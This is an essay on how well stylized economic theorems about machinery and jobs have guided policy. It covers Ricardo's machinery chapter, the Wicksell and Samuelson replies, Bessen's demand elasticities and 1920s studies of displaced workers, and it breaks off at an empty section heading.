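# The Track Record of Stylized Economic Theorems as Guides to Technology Policy

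## What an economic theorem about machines claims, and how its record can be scored

Economists have argued for two centuries about whether labour-saving machines leave workers worse off. Many of their best-known answers are stylized theorems. A stylized theorem is a conclusion proved in a deliberately simplified model, and it holds wherever the model's assumptions hold. David Ricardo shaped much of the debate in 1821, when he withdrew his earlier optimism about machinery. Later economists offered proofs that displaced workers must find new jobs, that automation must raise wages, and that governments should, or should not, tax machines.

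A theorem states that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. Its proof does not show that the assumptions are true. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface, but a navigator who relies on that rule across an ocean will miss the port because the Earth is curved. Similarly, a minister who relies on a valid economic theorem can choose the wrong policy if one of its assumptions is false in the minister's country.

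### An economy of hot dogs and buns

Paul Krugman, in *The Accidental Theorist* (1997), described an economy that makes only hot dogs and buns. Consumers insist on one bun with each hot dog. Labour is the only input, and either item takes two person-days to make. With 120 million workers, the economy makes 30 million hot dogs and 30 million buns a day, and each industry employs 60 million people.

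Then a new technique cuts the labour needed to make a hot dog from two days to one. If everyone still works, the economy can make 40 million hot dogs and 40 million buns, with 40 million people making hot dogs and 80 million baking buns. Hot-dog output has risen by a third and hot-dog employment has fallen by a third, but total employment has not changed.

The story already contains most of the concepts economists use on this subject. Labour demand is the amount of work that employers want to buy at a given wage. In the hot-dog trade, it equals the number of hot dogs sold multiplied by the days of work each one takes. A labour-saving technique reduces the work needed per hot dog, but it also makes hot dogs cheaper, so more are sold. The net effect depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price changes by one per cent. The trade sheds workers if the elasticity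 is below 1 and hires if it is above 1. In the story, if competition keeps prices down to labour costs, the price of a hot dog halves while sales rise by only a third. That is an elasticity of about 0.4, so the trade sheds workers.

The story also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. A bun takes two days of work whether the bakers make one or 40 million. Robert Solow pointed out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) that this assumes there is no scarce resource, such as land, that people cannot add to. If the bakers depended on a fixed area of wheat fields, each of the extra 20 million would add less bread than the bakers before them, and the economy would make fewer than 40 million buns.

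In Krugman's example, one industry loses 20 million jobs, but the economy as a whole has no net job loss. Both results describe the long run, after workers and prices have finished adjusting. In the short run, before that adjustment is complete, 20 million people have to leave one trade, learn another and perhaps move house. Krugman's arithmetic leaves out this period, and neither run has a fixed length in years.

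Krugman's conclusion holds only if total spending keeps up with output. He argues that if the economy produces and sells twice as much, incomes double too, so there is no reason for consumption to lag. He grants that slumps happen, but says they come from people trying to hold more cash than exists, and that issuing more money usually cures them. Much of the two-century argument over machines has been about whether spending keeps up as reliably as he suggests.

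### Which assumptions matter

Some of the simplifications in the story are harmless. The conclusion still holds if there are 12 million workers, or if the meal is soup and bread. But if machines could make both items without workers, bakeries would hire no one and the conclusion would fail. An assumption is critical if changing it reverses or removes the conclusion. Other assumptions only simplify the algebra.

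Solow called such assumptions "crucial" and asked only that these be reasonably realistic. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, made the same idea central to his book *Economics Rules* (2015), and Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018) describe his example of a cigarette tax in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*. In the textbook model of a competitive market, the tax raises the price of cigarettes. The model has an unrealistic number of tobacco firms, but a more realistic number would still give a higher price, so the assumption is not critical for this purpose.

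The minimum wage is a harder case. An article from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out two models of it. In one, employers take the going wage as given, and a minimum wage reduces employment. In the other, employers have some power to set wages, and a minimum wage can increase employment. Both proofs are sound, and the choice between them depends on whether employers have that power.

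Which assumptions are critical also depends on the question. Rodrik took up this point in *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), a reply to his commentators. Solow had noticed long before that transport costs are negligible in Ricardo's theory of trade but vital in Johann von Thünen's theory of where farmers locate their crops. We can therefore check the assumptions that a particular conclusion depends on, but we can't certify a model as realistic enough in general.

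### Why the scores depend on definitions

Scoring a theorem about machines and jobs requires deciding what outcome would count against it. Economists have been careless about this. "Technological unemployment", the usual name for job loss caused by new techniques, probably dates from 1928, when the economist Sumner Slichter used it. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, searched twelve leading economics journals for the phrase and found 153 articles. They discarded 20 that were not original research or did not really use the term, and read the remaining 133 closely.

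Of these, 85 gave no definition at all, and most of the other 48 offered only a few words. Sixty-seven gave no indication of whether the term applied to a whole economy, an occupation or an individual worker, and 95 gave none of how long the unemployment lasts. Even so, 97 articles treated technological unemployment as possible in theory and only four denied it. Küsters and Schneider suspect that part of this apparent consensus is a mutual misunderstanding. That seems right, because economists can easily agree that technological unemployment is possible while meaning different things by it. Their search also misses economists who wrote about the same problem under other names, such as "labour displacement".

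Because the term "technological unemployment" is vague, the same finding can count for or against a claim. If weavers lose their work to a loom and find other jobs two years later, a writer who means unemployment within an occupation can call that technological unemployment, while a writer who means the national unemployment rate can deny that any occurred. Küsters and Schneider recommend adding words for scale and duration, such as temporary unemployment in one occupation. Each claim has to specify whose unemployment it means, how large it is and how long it lasts.

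The mechanisation of English bootmaking could support either a pessimistic or an optimistic view of machines, depending on which outcome is measured. The economic historian Hillary Vipond traced bootmakers through more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911, and her abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). Machines eliminated 152,000 artisan jobs and 144,000 new ones emerged, a net loss of 8,000 over six decades. Established bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, because the craft shrank mainly through young men no longer entering it.

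Even the figures are missing for earlier periods such as the industrial revolution, when Britain had no national unemployment statistics. Schneider therefore relied on more than 200 written sources about the availability of work, as he explained in Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology*. In *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), he called the end of hand spinning one of the earliest examples of large-scale technological unemployment. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, in a 2015 survey of past anxieties about machines, doubted that there was much technological unemployment in that period.

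### Five kinds of failure

A theorem can fail as a guide to policy in five ways. The logic can be faulty, a critical assumption can be false, a parameter can have the wrong value, the time horizon can be wrong, or the theorem can be true but answer a different question from the one policymakers were asking.

Published proofs rarely contain faulty logic, but people often reason badly when they use them. Krugman criticized William Greider, a *Rolling Stone* reporter, whose book *One World, Ready or Not* described industry after industry in which output grew while jobs disappeared. Greider concluded that global supply was outrunning demand. Drawing that conclusion about the whole economy from individual industries is a fallacy of composition. Krugman countered that the US economy had added 45 million jobs in 25 years, most of them in services.

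Solow's paper contains the classic case of a false critical assumption. The growth model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar assumes that a unit of output needs a fixed amount of capital, *a*, and a fixed amount of labour, and that neither can be substituted for the other. If people save a fraction *s* of income, the capital stock grows at the rate *s/a*, while the labour force grows at its own rate, *n*. For example, if people save 10 per cent of income and a unit of yearly output takes four units of capital, capital grows by 2.5 per cent a year. If the labour force grows by 3 per cent, then after twenty years more than nine workers in a hundred have no equipment to work with. If it grows by 2 per cent, machines stand idle. The economy is on a knife-edge because it avoids both outcomes only when the two rates are exactly equal.

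Solow kept the rest of the model and let firms vary the mix of capital and labour. Capital per worker, *r*, then changes at the rate *sF(r,1) − nr*, where *F(r,1)* is output per worker. The first term is new saving and the second is dilution from new workers. Under ordinary conditions, saving exceeds dilution when *r* is low and falls short of it when *r* is high, so *r* settles at a stable value and the knife-edge disappears. But Solow's result also depends on a critical assumption, that employment equals the labour force from the start. His model can therefore establish that steady growth with full employment is possible, but not that an economy will get there.

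A theorem can also have the right form but use a wrong number. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, modelled labour demand in a single competitive industry. Output is *A × L*, where *L* is labour and *A* is efficiency, and price is the wage divided by *A*. Employment is therefore the quantity consumers demand at that price, divided by *A*. A one per cent rise in *A* changes employment by *ε − 1* per cent, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. Bessen then estimated *ε* for three American industries at the start and end of long data series. The last column applies the formula.

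| Industry | Year | Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs from a 1% rise in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.13% |
| Cotton cloth | 1995 | 0.02 | −0.98% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.49% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.84% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.77% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.85% |

When cloth was expensive, most people had unmet uses for it, and a lower price brought in many new purchases. Once they had enough, further price cuts increased sales only a little. An adviser in 1810 who promised that better looms would bring more weaving jobs would have been right for generations, but the same formula with the same number would have been badly wrong by the late twentieth century. American broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Trade accounts for some of that fall, and Bessen's simple model leaves out close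 substitutes for cloth, so the direction in which the elasticities changed is more reliable than their exact values.

Economists can get the time horizon wrong in either direction. Solow criticized Harrod and Domar for studying long-run problems with short-run tools, such as the assumption that capital and labor are used in fixed proportions, which is reasonable for a factory this year but not for a country over thirty years. The opposite mistake is to apply a long-run result to people facing short-run effects. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) accepts that technology has created more jobs than it destroyed in aggregate over the past two hundred years, but adds that workers often went through unemployment and saw their skills lose value along the way. Joseph Schumpeter, who favored innovation, noted in 1939 that job loss that looks temporary in the statistics is often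 permanent for the worker.

Rodrik's example of a true answer to the wrong question comes from trade. A trade economist can prove that two countries gain in total from exchange, but whether a particular trade agreement is good also depends on who loses, whether anyone will compensate them, and how the agreement affects foreign relations. Rodrik adds that economists often know these caveats but keep quiet about them for fear of helping protectionists. The hot-dog economy has the same limitation, because a proof that total employment is unchanged doesn't help a government decide whether to pay for retraining.

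### Limits of any such record

Nobody has drawn a random sample of economic theorems and checked them. People mostly remember theorems that came from famous economists or went spectacularly wrong, and tend to forget dull ones that held up. The record is also distorted because economists write about machines and jobs when people are already worried about them. In Küsters and Schneider's collection, articles cluster in the 1930s, with smaller rises in the 1960s and 1970s and again after 2010, and the most common example is the United States in the 1920s or 1930s. The profession also keeps no list of its failures. Rodrik argues that economists rarely reject models, since one that fails here and now may work later or elsewhere.

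A warning can also change the outcome it warned of. Jean-Baptiste Say, the French economist, recommended public works for workers displaced by machines. Slichter proposed a dismissal wage, which a firm would owe to any worker it replaced with new technology. If a government adopts such a measure and the displaced workers get by, a scorer who looks only at unemployment figures will mark the pessimist wrong. Reassurance can change the outcome too, because a government that trusts workers to find new jobs unaided may withhold the help that would have made the optimist right.

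Popular predictions need to be scored separately from theorems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10 or 20 per cent. Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, discussed this warning alongside the story of the Victorian bootmakers. A forecast like this is easier to mark right or wrong than most theorems because it has a number and a deadline. But if the forecaster has published no model, we can't tell from a wrong forecast which assumption failed. Krugman complained that Greider had a theory without knowing it. If someone else fills in a forecaster's missing assumptions afterwards, the score applies to that person's reconstruction, not to the forecaster's own theory.

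## Ricardo's argument that machinery can reduce employment

The first edition of David Ricardo's main work, published in 1817, did not mention any harm that machines might do to workers. In 1819, as a new member of Parliament, he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He withdrew that opinion in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition.

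In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo first described the view he was giving up, that machinery benefits workers. He had reasoned that if machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings but demand only doubled, some stocking workers would lose their jobs. But the capital that paid them would still exist, and its owner would want to hire people to make something else. Since people's wants have no limit, someone would buy it. Wages would therefore hold up, and workers would gain from cheaper goods.

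Ricardo now rejected one step in this reasoning. He argued that if the owner turns the capital that paid the workers into a machine, it is no longer available to pay them.

### The farmer's £20,000

Ricardo's example is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. He has £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is fixed capital (buildings and implements). The other £13,000 is circulating capital, the food and necessities he uses to pay his workers. Each year the workers produce £15,000 of goods. He consumes £2,000 of that, a 10 per cent profit on his capital, and keeps £13,000 for next year's wages.

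One year the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine. It is worth £7,500, the same as the food that the other half produce. He is as rich as before, but much of his wealth is now a machine instead of food. After he consumes his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 worth of food left to pay wages.

| | Before | Year the machine is built | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital in use | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
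| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's consumption | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At a wage of £25 a year, the farmer could pay 520 men before he had the machine and 220 after. His own income has not changed, so he has no reason to care about the lost jobs.

Ricardo distinguished gross produce, which is everything the workers make, from net produce, which is what remains for the owners after replacing the workers' keep. In his example, gross produce falls from £15,000 to £7,500 while net produce stays at £2,000. He had assumed that the two always rise together, but the example shows that they need not. He thought a country's power to employ people depended on gross produce. He later added that jobs can disappear even when gross produce rises, since a farmer who uses the food of fifty labourers to feed horses instead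 may harvest more with fewer men.

The example relies on what economists came to call the wage fund, a stock of goods saved in advance from which employers pay wages. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, thought it nearly self-evident that wages depend on the size of this fund relative to the number of labourers. Frank Taussig, in *Wages and Capital*, judged that Ricardo had held the doctrine as unreservedly as any later writer. Critics attacked it in the 1860s, and John Stuart Mill withdrew his support. According to the economist William Breit, economists had replaced it by 1890 with marginal productivity analysis, in which an employer hires until the last worker adds only as much as he costs. The example is weaker without a fixed fund, because an employer who can borrow or import food can build the machine without cutting his wage bill so sharply.

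### What Ricardo left unstated

Ricardo's arithmetic is correct, but he did not explain why the wage bill would stay at £5,500. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) looked for assumptions that would produce exactly his numbers, and allowed that others might too.

The model assumes an economy that isn't growing. Capitalists stop producing if their profit falls below 10 per cent. At that rate they save nothing, and landlords do not invest their rents, so a wage fund that has shrunk never recovers. The model also assumes that fixed capital never wears out, that workers are paid in corn, and that at first everyone consumes only corn.

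The machine must also leave the rate of profit unchanged. In Ricardo's theory that rate depends on the worst land in cultivation, which earns no rent, so Freni and Salvadori suppose that the machine works only on better land. The first farmer to consider it expects an extra profit. Once farmers have adopted it, competition for the better land raises the rent, so the gain goes to the landlord and profits return to 10 per cent.

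If landlords spend that rent on a luxury made entirely by hand, they create jobs. In the reconstruction, the machine removes 7,500 units of employment, and the luxury trade replaces all of them if the extra rent reaches 8,250 units of corn, more than half of what the farm originally produced. Ricardo himself observed that workers should prefer the rich to spend their money on servants instead of fine furniture.

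The result is less secure outside farming. Ricardo claimed that it would be the same if a clothier installed the machine. But Freni and Salvadori point out that a cheaper way of making workers' clothes must raise the rate of profit, and with it saving and growth. His exact numbers hold only if the new method costs the same as the old one, which they call too strong an assumption to be of much interest. They still think a clothier's machine could reduce employment.

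Freni and Salvadori also insist that their strong assumptions do not make job losses rare, because the assumptions mainly serve to isolate the effect. This is fair for temporary losses, but permanent losses depend critically on the assumption of no growth. They accept that in a growing economy, new investment absorbs the displaced workers, and the machine causes only a slowdown and some unemployment between jobs.

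### Wicksell's objection and Samuelson's reply

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that Ricardo had ended his analysis too early. The 300 dismissed men in the farmer's example would look for work and accept lower pay, and at lower wages, farms still using the old methods could profitably hire more workers. Everyone would end up employed. Total output could not fall, because the country would have the same land and people, and the old methods would still be available if the new one produced less. Wicksell wrote a manuscript on the subject in 1923, but it appeared only when Jonung (1981) presented it in the *Economic Journal*, in *Introduction to "Ricardo on Machinery and the present Unemployment"*.

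Wicksell's argument offers workers limited reassurance, because they keep their jobs by taking a pay cut. In *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, Humphrey (2004) summarises Wicksell's view that innovation preserves jobs and raises output but benefits everyone only if profit-sharing accompanies it.

Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo's argument in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988). He pointed out that Wicksell had left out Ricardo's assumption that the number of workers adjusts to keep wages at subsistence, the least on which a family can live and replace itself. Under this assumption, when wages fall below that level, the population shrinks until they recover.

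Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 workers produce 150 sacks of corn, live on one sack each, and leave 50 for the owners. A machine raises the output of the same 100 workers to 155 sacks, but the last worker hired now adds only 0.8 of a sack, so that becomes the wage. The workers get 80 sacks and the owners 75. This is Wicksell's outcome, with higher output, full employment and lower pay. But if nobody can live on 0.8 of a sack, the population falls, say to 70, at which point the last worker adds a full sack again. Output is then 130 sacks, and the workers get 70 and the owners 60. Net produce has risen from 50 to 60 while gross produce has fallen from 150 to 130, as Ricardo said it could.

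Samuelson therefore defended Ricardo's logic, but his defense assumes that the working population shrinks when wages fall. Britain's working population instead grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026).

### Spinners and weavers

Ricardo's contemporaries could watch machines replace people in the cotton industry. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, argue that cotton probably shaped both his early optimism about machinery and his later view that it can reduce employment. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, it took 300 hours on a power-assisted machine. Cheap yarn then created a lot of work for handloom weavers, who wove it into cloth at home, and many former spinners took up weaving. Weavers prospered from about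 1780 to 1800, so anyone who generalised from their experience would have found the optimistic view of machinery convincing.

That impression was too optimistic even for spinning. In Past & Present, Schneider estimates that hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax had employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population. Cotton handlooms employed 108,000 people in 1788, so weaving can have absorbed only a small share of the displaced spinners. He finds that unemployment and underemployment lasted until at least the 1830s.

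Weavers' earnings fell next, from an average of 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds by 1818–1825. The committee heard from weavers who were petitioning for help and had some reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson find the same collapse in other sources, including some unsympathetic to the weavers.

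Ricardo joined the Commons committee on the Poor Laws in 1819, the year of the Peterloo massacre, when troops broke up a mass meeting for political reform in Manchester. Acemoglu and Johnson infer that such events changed his mind. They base this partly on his rejection of a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo did not mention the weavers in his chapter, and he blamed his earlier mistake on a faulty assumption about net and gross income.

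The power loom also can't explain the whole fall in weavers' pay. Power looms spread widely only in the 1820s, and Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers. Yet the average wage across the cotton industry dropped by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820.

The weavers' experience resembles Wicksell's account more than Ricardo's. Employment in cotton as a whole grew from 168,000 in 1788 to 336,000 in 1820, and there were still 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s. Hand weaving survived alongside machine weaving because the weavers accepted less and less pay. Some did so to stay out of the factories, although Acemoglu and Johnson stress that there were few other jobs. Ricardo was right that machinery could badly hurt workers, but his example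 is about lost jobs, and the harm to the weavers came mostly through lower pay.

### Wages across the economy

Whether British workers as a whole lost out depends partly on how historians measure the cost of living. Acemoglu and Johnson compare four estimates of the growth in real (price-adjusted) wages between 1770 and 1833, which range from 8 to 40 per cent. The estimates differ because they use different price indices and count different workers' wages. Even the highest amounts to only about half a per cent a year. In all the competing series, real wages barely rose until well into the 1810s, or in some until the later 1820s, and were growing steadily by the late 1830s.

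Economists call this long stagnation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, and often blame machines for it. The Economist disagrees, arguing that wages grew no more slowly than in the previous half-century, and that growth was slow because machines were still scarce, with only about 160,000 horsepower in use across Britain by 1830. It adds that unemployment was generally modest, though that claim relies on later reconstruction. War, bad harvests and rapid population growth also held down living standards. Slow average wage growth is therefore poor evidence for Ricardo's mechanism, while the weavers' experience is much better evidence that particular groups lost heavily.

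Ricardo expected the damage to pass. Machines make goods cheaper, so owners can save more each year, and he thought these savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the one the machine had used up. The damage did pass, but not soon. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared prosperity from about 1850, and they credit new kinds of work in railways and heavy industry, along with trade unions and wider voting rights. A man who was weaving in 1806 and had perhaps thirty working years left would have stopped working before then.

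Ricardo also qualified his example in a way that later evidence supports. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, while real inventions spread gradually and mostly affect how owners invest new savings. If so, a machine should reduce new jobs in the old trade more than it displaces existing workers. Vipond's Victorian bootmakers fit this pattern. In the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, she attributes the safety of men already in the trade to slow adoption and persistent demand. However, bootmaking is a single trade and mechanised decades after cotton. Vipond (2020), in *A Shoemaker's Tale*, noted that nobody had yet measured how many workers the new machines left temporarily unemployed across England.

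### Why Ricardo still favoured machinery

Ricardo wrote that workers were right to think machinery often harmed them, but he hoped no reader would conclude that the state should discourage it. He pointed to the growth of savings and, separately from the farmer's accounts, argued that owners who could not use machines at home would send their capital abroad. That capital would then employ nobody at home, whereas machines would at least need some workers to build and run them. A country that refused machinery would also trade on worse terms, giving up goods that took two days' labour to make for foreign goods that took one.

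Joseph Schumpeter later coined the phrase "Ricardian vice" for the habit of drawing policy directly from a highly simplified model. Ricardo avoided this habit in the chapter. He claimed only that machinery "may be attended with" a fall in gross produce, and his advice depended on other facts, such as how easily capital could move and what rival countries would do.

His readers drew opposite conclusions from the chapter. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch read it as supporting workers who opposed machines, while Mill and, much later, John Hicks read it as a rebuttal to those workers. The text supports both readings, because Ricardo showed that machines could hurt workers and also that banning machines could hurt them more. He considered only whether to discourage machinery and proposed nothing for the men the farmer could no longer pay.

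## The interwar arguments that displaced workers would be rehired

About a century after Ricardo added his chapter on machinery, economists in the United States were again arguing over whether workers displaced by machines would find other jobs. In a 1996 history of the debate, quoted in EconoSpeak's blog post *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), Gregory Woirol identified three periods in which they broadly agreed on an answer. From 1927 to 1929, most held that people would spend what they saved on cheaper goods, and that this spending would create new jobs. From 1933 to 1940, they expected prices and wages to adjust until employers had hired everyone. By the late 1940s, they had concluded that no mechanism in the economy guarantees displaced workers a job.

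New statistics set off the argument. Output per factory worker had grown by 3.8 per cent a year in the 1920s, against 1.7 per cent between 1899 and 1914. Earlier in the 1920s, Americans had worried about a shortage of labour because Congress had restricted immigration. Harry Jerome began a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research to find out whether machines could make up for the missing immigrants. By the time he published it as *Mechanization in Industry* (Jerome 1934), people feared a surplus of workers instead.

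In 1927 four sets of productivity data appeared within three months. *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer* (Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, 2010) describes the alarm when the data showed some industries producing more per worker while employing fewer people. In a statement in *Unemployment in the United States*, organised labour calculated that factories made 42 per cent more goods in 1929 than in 1919, with 585,000 fewer workers. The *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands" in February 1928, twenty months before the stock market crash (History News Network, *The Future of Work, a History*).

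### The purchasing-power argument

The argument that displaced workers would be rehired predated the interwar years. Jean-Baptiste Say had argued that producing goods also generates the income to buy them, a principle known as Say's law or the law of markets. In 1825 J. R. McCulloch applied it to workers, reasoning that if an economy cannot have a general glut of goods, it cannot have a general glut of labour. Paul Douglas and Aaron Director revived the argument in *The Problem of Unemployment* (1931).

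Take again a competitive industry whose only cost is labour, so that the price is the wage *w* divided by output per worker *A*. If the elasticity of demand is a constant *ε*, customers buy *k × (w/A)^(−ε)* units, where *k* reflects the size of the market. Dividing by *A* gives employment *L*:

*L = k × w^(−ε) × A^(ε − 1)*

If the wage is fixed, employment is therefore proportional to productivity raised to the power *ε − 1*. The table shows the effect of doubling productivity, with every starting level set at 1.

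| Elasticity of demand | Price | Quantity sold | Jobs | Total spending on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Jobs and spending move together because the industry pays out all its revenue as wages. Suppose it had 100 workers, each earning a dollar an hour. At an elasticity of 0.5, 29 of them lose their jobs, and customers spend $71 an hour on the product instead of $100. If customers spend the other $29 on goods whose makers also pay out all their revenue as wages, those makers can hire 29 people at the same wage.

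In the economy-wide argument, total employment recovers whatever the elasticity is, and the elasticity determines only how many people have to change trades. At an elasticity of 2, the industry expands by drawing workers and spending away from other industries.

However, the conclusion depends on timing, because the 29 displaced workers were customers too. If they stop spending before anyone hires them, the $29 drop in their spending cancels the extra $29 that other customers can now spend, and no other industry has a reason to hire. The argument works if the displaced workers live on savings or if new employers hire them quickly.

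Emil Lederer, a socialist economist who taught in Germany until the Nazis drove him out in 1933, had noticed a similar problem in farming. In a 1925 example reported by Allgoewer (2003) in *Emil Lederer*, an exceptional harvest can push food prices down so far that farmers lose more income than their customers gain, and farmers' reduced spending can then start a general crisis. Lederer thought this was unusual and that markets normally corrected such disturbances. He blamed periodic crises on wages lagging behind prices in a boom, which shifts income towards profits. Owners invest those profits in new capacity, and workers cannot afford enough goods to keep it in use. In 1931 he extended his analysis of crises to labour-saving technical progress.

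Hans Neisser criticised the purchasing-power argument in a 1942 article in the *American Economic Review*. Bakvis (1973), in *"Permanent" Technological Unemployment Reconsidered*, explains two unstated conditions that Neisser found in it. The industries that receive the extra spending must be able to increase output without raising prices, since otherwise some of the money goes to higher prices instead of more work. A dollar of sales must also support the same number of jobs in every industry that gains or loses customers.

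The calculation above meets both conditions only because labour is the sole cost and firms can expand without their costs rising. If the $29 goes to an industry that spends half its revenue on wages, it directly supports only 14 or 15 jobs. The other half of the money goes to suppliers and owners, who may or may not spend it on things that need workers. Katselidis and colleagues report a related observation by the economist Sumner Slichter, who pointed out in 1929 that demand had grown enormously for many goods that took little labour to make.

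### Why the elasticity falls as goods get cheaper

The number of workers who have to move also changes over time. In the American estimates quoted earlier, demand for cloth, steel and cars was highly elastic at first and later became inelastic. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains this by assuming that each buyer has many uses for a good, some more valuable than others, and buys it for every use worth more than the price.

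Suppose people have 100 uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly between nothing and 100 hours' pay. When a yard takes 80 hours to make, 20 of the uses are worth the price, and the industry needs 1,600 hours of work. At 50 hours a yard, it sells 50 yards and needs 2,500 hours. At 20 hours a yard, it sells 80 yards and needs 1,600 hours again. Employment therefore rises and then falls as productivity improves. The elasticity of demand at price *p* is *p/(100 − p)*, which is above 1 until the price drops to 50 hours and below 1 after that. Bessen proves that the elasticity also passes from above 1 to below 1 under several other common distributions of values.

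His account fits the history of American cotton cloth. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more people. Population and incomes were also growing, so cheaper cloth does not explain all of that increase. Bessen's model also tracks production jobs in steel and cars well over long periods. It misses the fall in employment during the Great Depression and the job losses that came once imports grew, after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles.

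Employment in the car industry peaked almost a century after employment in textiles, so anyone studying American industry in the 1920s could find examples for either side. Telephone operators were one of the optimists' better examples. Jerome's chapter *The Effects of Mechanization* reports that the Bell system employed 118,470 operators in 1921 and 143,979 in 1930. The number rose despite the spread of dial telephones because telephone traffic grew faster than output per operator.

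### What happened to displaced workers in the 1920s

Jerome also cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that Bell would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if productivity had stayed at its 1921 level. He called this "constructive displacement", meaning jobs that would have existed without the improvement, whether or not anyone was dismissed. Popular discussion often confused it with layoffs. The labour statement in *Unemployment in the United States* claimed that each new light-bulb machine "threw 992 men out of work". But output per man is not enough to work out how many bulbs people would have bought at the old price, or how many bulb makers lost their jobs.

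Even the figure for constructive displacement depends on how it is calculated. Jerome imagined an industry that employs 100 workers in 1927, 100 in 1928 and 150 in 1929, while its output rises from 1,000 units to 2,000 and then 6,000. Applying the improvement in productivity since 1927 to the output of 1929 gives a displacement of 450 workers, while applying it to the output of 1927 gives 75. Adding up the yearly changes gives 250 or 100, depending on whether each year's improvement is applied to that year's output or the previous year's. Actual employment rises by 50. For the tyre industry between 1922 and 1929, the four methods gave figures between about 13,000 and 36,000.

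The economist David Weintraub made a more useful estimate by comparing the jobs lost to higher productivity with the jobs gained from higher output. Of every 100 workers American manufacturing needed in 1920, higher output per man had made 32 unnecessary by 1929, and growth in output had reabsorbed 27. Weintraub also estimated that reabsorption took about a year and a half if no recession interfered. Across manufacturing, railways and coal mining together, about a million more jobs disappeared than output growth replaced. Services and distribution expanded, and Jerome saw no significant fall in the share of the population who reported an occupation.

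At the level of the whole economy, then, the purchasing-power argument did fairly well in the 1920s. But Weintraub counted jobs, and the people who filled the new ones were not necessarily the people who had lost the old ones. Isador Lubin, of the Institute of Economics in Washington, studied 754 workers laid off from factories in three American cities in 1928. *Unemployment in the United States* gives his results:

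- Of those who found a new job, 11.5 per cent did so within a month. More than 60 per cent had been out of work for over three months and 32 per cent for six months or more.
- Fewer than one in three found even temporary work in the meantime, and most had to live on their savings.
- Only a third of those who found work stayed in the same industry, and 54 per cent changed their kind of work completely. Trained clothing cutters became petrol station attendants and watchmen.
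- Nearly half of those who found work, 48 per cent, took lower pay. Few men over 45 found work at all.

Two other surveys of displaced workers, by R. J. Myers and by Ewan Clague and W. J. Couper, also found many people in worse-paid jobs. Myers had the most favourable result, with about 54 per cent earning at least as much as before. None of these pay figures shows what similar workers who kept their jobs earned, and laid-off workers may have been less productive on average to begin with. Jerome mentioned the suggestion that employers used the arrival of new machinery as an occasion to dismiss their least efficient workers. The long spells without work are harder to discount, however, because Lubin's workers were looking for jobs in a boom.

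Only 15 per cent of the 754 displaced workers surveyed found work in the "newer" industries that were supposed to absorb them, such as car repair and hotels. Unions used the survey to argue for a shorter working week, higher wages, federal employment offices and vocational guidance. Shorter hours and higher wages would have spread or increased the demand for labour across the economy, while employment offices and vocational guidance addressed the delay before workers were rehired, which the purchasing-power argument left out.

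Jerome concluded that technical change tended to leave the men it displaced unemployed for a substantial period, and often on a lower wage afterwards. He was not convinced that it created a growing number of permanently unemployed people. But he added that if industry displaces workers faster than it absorbs them, a pool of temporarily unemployed people can persist even though its members keep changing. Suppose new machines displace 1,000 people a month and each takes 18 months to find work. At any time, 18,000 of them will then be unemployed, though none of them permanently.

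### Flexible wages and the Great Depression

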